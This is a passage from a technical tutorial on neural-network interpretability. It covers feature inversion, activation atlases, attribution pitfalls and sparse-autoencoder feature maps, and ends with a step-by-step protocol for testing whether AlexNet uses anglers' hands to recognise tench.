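The next check is to repeat the inversion from, say, 20 different noise images. If all 20 results match the original image's code equally well but only some show the lawn, the layer records the lawn weakly or not at all.

People who haven't seen the originals should also judge the reconstructions. For example, one can invert the features of 50 photographs of Labradors on grass and 50 on snow, shuffle the reconstructions, and ask these people whether each dog is standing on grass or snow. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers out of 100.

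Repeating the inversions on an untrained copy of AlexNet, with several sets of random weights, shows how much of the result is due to training.

Testing whether the Labrador score depends on the lawn requires an intervention. Take the average seventh-layer code of the Labradors on grass and subtract that of the Labradors on snow. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction u. For each photograph, replace the code h with

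h′ = h − (h·u − m)u

where m is the average of h·u over all 100 photographs. This gives every photograph the same value along u. AlexNet's class scores are weighted sums of the seventh layer's activations, so if w is the list of weights for "Labrador", the score falls by (h·u − m)(w·u). With h·u = 6, m = 2 and w·u = 0.5, it falls by 2. If w·u is zero, it doesn't change, however clearly the lawn appears in the inversion.

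Other directions may also contain information about the lawn. After the edit, one should train a new classifier to tell grass from snow using the edited codes and test it on other photographs. If it still succeeds, one has to remove its direction too and repeat the process until a new classifier does no better than chance. Removing the same number of random directions instead shows how much the Labrador score would change anyway. If removing the lawn directions lowers the score no more than that, the network didn't need the lawn to recognise these dogs.

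## Using maps, optimised images and inversion together

A t-SNE map doesn't show what neighbouring photographs share, an optimised image doesn't show how common its pattern is, and inversion works on one code at a time. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) combined these methods in the activation atlas, a map that shows an optimised image in place of each small group of points.

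### Building an activation atlas

To build their atlases for GoogLeNet, Carter and colleagues ran one million random ImageNet training photographs through the network. For each photograph, they saved the activations at one random position, away from the edges, in the layer they wanted to map. Each saved vector has one activation per channel, for example 512. They found that 100,000 vectors were often enough.

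Each point on this map represents a patch of a photograph, not the whole photograph. A photograph of a dog on a beach, for example, might contribute a patch of fur or sand.

UMAP then reduced each vector to two coordinates. Carter and colleagues drew a grid over the result and averaged the vectors in each cell. They had no standard cell size, and they compare choosing one to choosing the width of the bars in a histogram. A million vectors would average 625 per cell on a 40 × 40 grid and about 39 per cell on a 160 × 160 grid. In some of their atlases, the cells shrink as the user zooms in.

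The last step makes an image for each cell. If v is the cell's average vector and h is the vector that the new image produces at one position, the program maximises

(h·v) × (cos θ)ⁿ

where θ is the angle between h and v. The dot product h·v alone can favour a strong activation in the wrong direction. With v = (3, 4), for example, the vector (0, 7) has a dot product of 28, while (3, 4) itself has only 25. Multiplying by the cosine once (n = 1) lowers the first score to 22.4 and leaves the second at 25.

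Carter and colleagues call this step feature inversion, but it is closer to activation maximisation because doubling h doubles the score. The image has to match the average vector's direction but not its length.

The program also labels each cell with a class. For every vector, it multiplies each activation by the slope of the class score with respect to that activation and adds up the products. This sum, called an attribution, estimates how much the vector contributed to the class. The label is the class with the highest average attribution in the cell.

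In the atlas of a middle layer, one corner showed animal heads, with fur below them, then legs and feet, then bare ground that gradually turned into beaches and water. The water cells supported classes such as "starfish" and "sea lion", although their images showed no animals. In a slightly later layer, windows, a crane and water all supported "fireboat", but the windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly. Optimised images of single channels don't show how common such combinations are or which classes share them.

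### What the averages hide

Suppose half the vectors in a cell are (10, 0), from dog snouts, and half are (0, 10), from wheels. Their average is (5, 5), and the program makes an image for it even though no patch in the cell has activations like that. Attributions are averaged too, so if the snouts raise a class score by 4 and the wheels lower it by 4, the average is zero and the cell seems irrelevant to the class.

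Errors in the layout make such mixed cells more likely. UMAP loses many near neighbours, as it did on the Wikipedia map, so a cell may well contain vectors that are far apart in the original activations. The optimisation can then add noise or miss part of the pattern. A strange image might come from a real feature, a bad layout or a failed optimisation, and the atlas alone doesn't show which. A natural-looking image doesn't prove that the feature is real either, because the techniques that suppress noise work just as well on a meaningless average.

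One can check a cell by scaling its vectors to length 1 and averaging them again. The new average has length 1 if all the vectors point the same way. For the snouts and wheels, its length is 0.71. Repeating the calculation with vectors drawn at random from the whole layer gives a baseline for a meaningless cell. Looking at a random selection of the original patches also helps.

Carter and colleagues tried grouping the vectors with clustering methods such as k-means, which work on the original activations and so avoid errors from the layout. They preferred the grid, partly because its images looked better and were easier to interpret, and partly because it lets users zoom. Those are good reasons to use the grid in a browsing tool, but groups from the original activations would be safer evidence about the network, even if their images look worse.

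They also traced paths across the map, such as one from a single fruit to many, but caution that they don't know how these paths run in the original activations. Atlases of two slightly different networks can't usefully be compared, and similar features appear in unrelated places even in atlases of two layers of the same network.

### The baseball and the shark

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues plotted the difference in attribution between them horizontally and used t-SNE to group similar activations vertically. In the plot for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one image on the shark's side resembled a baseball. They suspected that a single detector responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

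They tested this by pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The network's top class changed to "great white shark" with a small baseball and to "baseball" with a larger one. In another plot, an image that supported "steam locomotive" lay on the "scuba diver" side, probably because the network used the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. Pasting a similar object into a photograph of a snorkeller also had the expected effect. Adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan was less effective at changing the class to "wok", which fits the noodle images' position closer to the middle of the plot.

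Single photographs are weak evidence, so they also tested ten patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches produced the intended class in about two out of five photographs, and in about half when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. As a control, they pasted in patches of random noise to see whether a patch worked just by covering the original object.

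This study follows the right pattern, in which researchers use a picture to form a hypothesis and then test it by changing real photographs. The two-in-five figure is the fairer measure, because choosing the best of several positions also favours lucky results. The researchers tested only one network and report that not every promising image led to an effective patch.

The test supports the claim that a baseball can make the network detect a shark, but it doesn't show why. A plain white ball of the same size would be a better control than noise and would show whether the stitching matters. To test whether the ball and the shark's mouth share a detector, one could find the channels that respond to both and set them to zero. If this stops the baseball from causing shark detections, but setting other channels to zero does not, the shared detector is probably the explanation.

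### Combined displays for one photograph

A year before the atlas, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined several methods to examine single photographs. Its "semantic dictionary" lists the most active channels at a chosen position and shows an optimised image for each, so the user sees something like a floppy ear or a dog's snout instead of a channel number. A second display shows one image for the combined activations at each position, drawn larger where the activations are stronger.

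Attribution then links these images to the class scores, which t-SNE and inversion cannot do. The user can see which channels raised the "Labrador retriever" score, then select one to see which channels in an earlier layer contributed to it.

Hundreds of channels are too many to follow in this way, so Olah and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation. It approximates a layer's activations as the sum of a few groups, each made up of channels and positions that tend to be active together. The program has to compute new groups for each photograph.

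Attribution can mislead because it is calculated as if the score changed at a constant rate. Suppose a score equals the larger of two activations, a = 5 and b = 4. The slope is 1 for a and 0 for b, so a gets an attribution of 5 and b gets none. But setting a to zero would lower the score only from 5 to 4. Setting a channel to zero and recalculating the score is an easy way to check its attribution. Olah and colleagues trust attribution between adjacent layers, where the relationship is essentially linear, and have found it more consistent for high-level features near the output than for pixels.

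### Maps of sparse-autoencoder features

In 2025 and 2026, maps of features found by sparse autoencoders have largely replaced the atlas. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation vector into directions, each with its own weight. If (1, 0) is the direction for snouts and (0, 1) is the direction for wheels, the vector (5, 5) breaks into both directions, each with a weight of 5. The atlas would show one blended image for that vector. Each point on the newer maps is usually one of these directions, so the map is an index of the features the network uses to build its representations.

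Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used UMAP to map 32,000 features that an autoencoder had extracted from DINOv2. The autoencoder reproduced more than 88% of the variance in DINOv2's activations with about eight active features per image patch. When the researchers coloured the map by how much each feature contributed to three tasks, the features most useful for outlining objects formed a tight group. But neighbours on such a map aren't necessarily active together. The similarity between two features' directions explained only 8% of the variation in how often they occurred together (a correlation of 0.28).

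One of the most important features for "rabbit" depended on the animal, although it responded almost everywhere except on it. When the researchers masked the rabbit, the feature disappeared. A heat map of the feature would suggest that the network relies on the background, so the researchers needed to alter the image, as with the pasted baseball, to find out what the feature depended on.

Many points on a feature map may be accidents of training the autoencoder. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP2 activations, with 4,096 features each and different random seeds. The average similarity between matched features was 0.16, where 1 would mean identical directions. For the 512 most heavily used features, which account for about 99% of the total activation, it was 0.92.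 Their interactive map sensibly draws heavily used features as larger points, which directs attention to those likely to reappear when the autoencoder is retrained.

In language models, each feature usually comes with a short description, written by another language model after reading texts that activate the feature. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for the language model Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 features per layer. The tool shows only the features whose descriptions match concepts the user has chosen, such as foods or animals.

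Beside the UMAP map, the tool draws a graph based on the original distances. It covers the features with overlapping balls and links two balls if they share a feature. In one case, two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP had distorted how close they were. The graph helps check the layout, but it can't correct a wrong description, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the descriptions.

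Steering tests what a feature does by changing its strength inside the model. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) combined a feature map with a steering demonstration, which the company withdrew in February 2026. Strengthening one feature made the model describe the Andromeda galaxy like a pirate. At a strength of 0.6, most of the facts were still correct. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, yet the language model that graded the answers still gave a high score. Steering is therefore good evidence that a feature affects the output, but a strong setting can change much else. According to the post, nobody had yet verified whether the features in one cluster, which seemed to describe different types of behaviour, had distinct effects.

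*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar test on images. When the researchers suppressed a feature for blue feathers, a vision transformer changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. A later version, *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025), makes such changes to individual patches and tests their effect on segmentation, the outlining of objects.

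*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest successor to the atlas. It groups directions into blocks, so a single feature can have its own map. One block in DINOv3 covered cabbages and cauliflowers. The researchers picked points along paths through its activations, made an image for each with MACO, and showed real patches from the same regions next to them. The images changed smoothly from leaves to florets. The smooth change alone is weak evidence, since a gradually moving target would probably produce gradually changing images even if no photograph lay in between. The real patches make it possible to check whether photographs do lie in between.

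The paper has better evidence for another block, which seemed to track lighting, because the researchers could vary the lighting directly and knew the true brightness in advance. They rendered twelve 3D models while moving the sun around them, and the block's strength followed the true brightness at every height of the sun.

### From a suspicious cluster to a tested claim

Suppose the earlier map of 10,000 photographs, based on AlexNet's seventh layer, has a cluster containing 40 of the 50 photographs of tench, a freshwater fish. The cluster also contains eight photographs from other classes, all showing somebody holding something. Many of the tench are also in an angler's hands, so the network may be recognising the fish partly by the hands.

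1. Check the island in the original activations. For each of the eight stray photographs, count the tench among its ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give an average of 0.05. If there are hardly any tench, the layout produced the mixture and the inquiry ends.

2. Look for hands outside the island. If they are just as common in photographs elsewhere on the map, they don't explain the grouping. Something else may, such as green water or pictures from the same website, but the inquiry into hands ends.

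3. Optimise nine images for the tench score, starting from different noise, and find the photographs of other classes with the highest tench scores. If neither set contains hands, drop the hypothesis. Their absence from the optimised images alone isn't enough, because optimisation can miss one of several patterns.

4. Take 100 new photographs of tench in people's hands. Make one copy of each with the hands painted out and another with an equal area of background painted out. If removing the hands leaves the seventh-layer code almost unchanged, the inquiry ends, since AlexNet calculates its class scores from this code alone. Otherwise, invert the codes of the original and the copy without hands, using the same prior and noise. If the fish has changed too, the editing may have damaged it, and the copies need redoing.

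5. Compare the tench scores of the two copies, having predicted that removing the hands will lower the score more. Suppose the average extra drop is 1.5, with a standard deviation of 4. With 100 photographs the standard error is 0.4, so this is strong support. An average of 0.3 would be within one standard error of zero and would end the inquiry.

6. Paste hands into 100 photographs of other fish, and pieces of driftwood of the same size and colour into copies of them. If the hands raise the tench score no more than the driftwood does, hands are not evidence for tench in general. The inquiry ends with a narrower claim, that removing hands from photographs of tench lowers the score.

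7. Count the correct answers for the copies from the fourth step. If the network recognises 80 tench with some background missing and 78 with the hands missing, it responds to hands but rarely needs them, and there is no serious shortcut to report. If it recognises only 45 without the hands, the tested claim is that AlexNet often fails to recognise a tench in such photographs once the hands are gone. Another network would need its own test.
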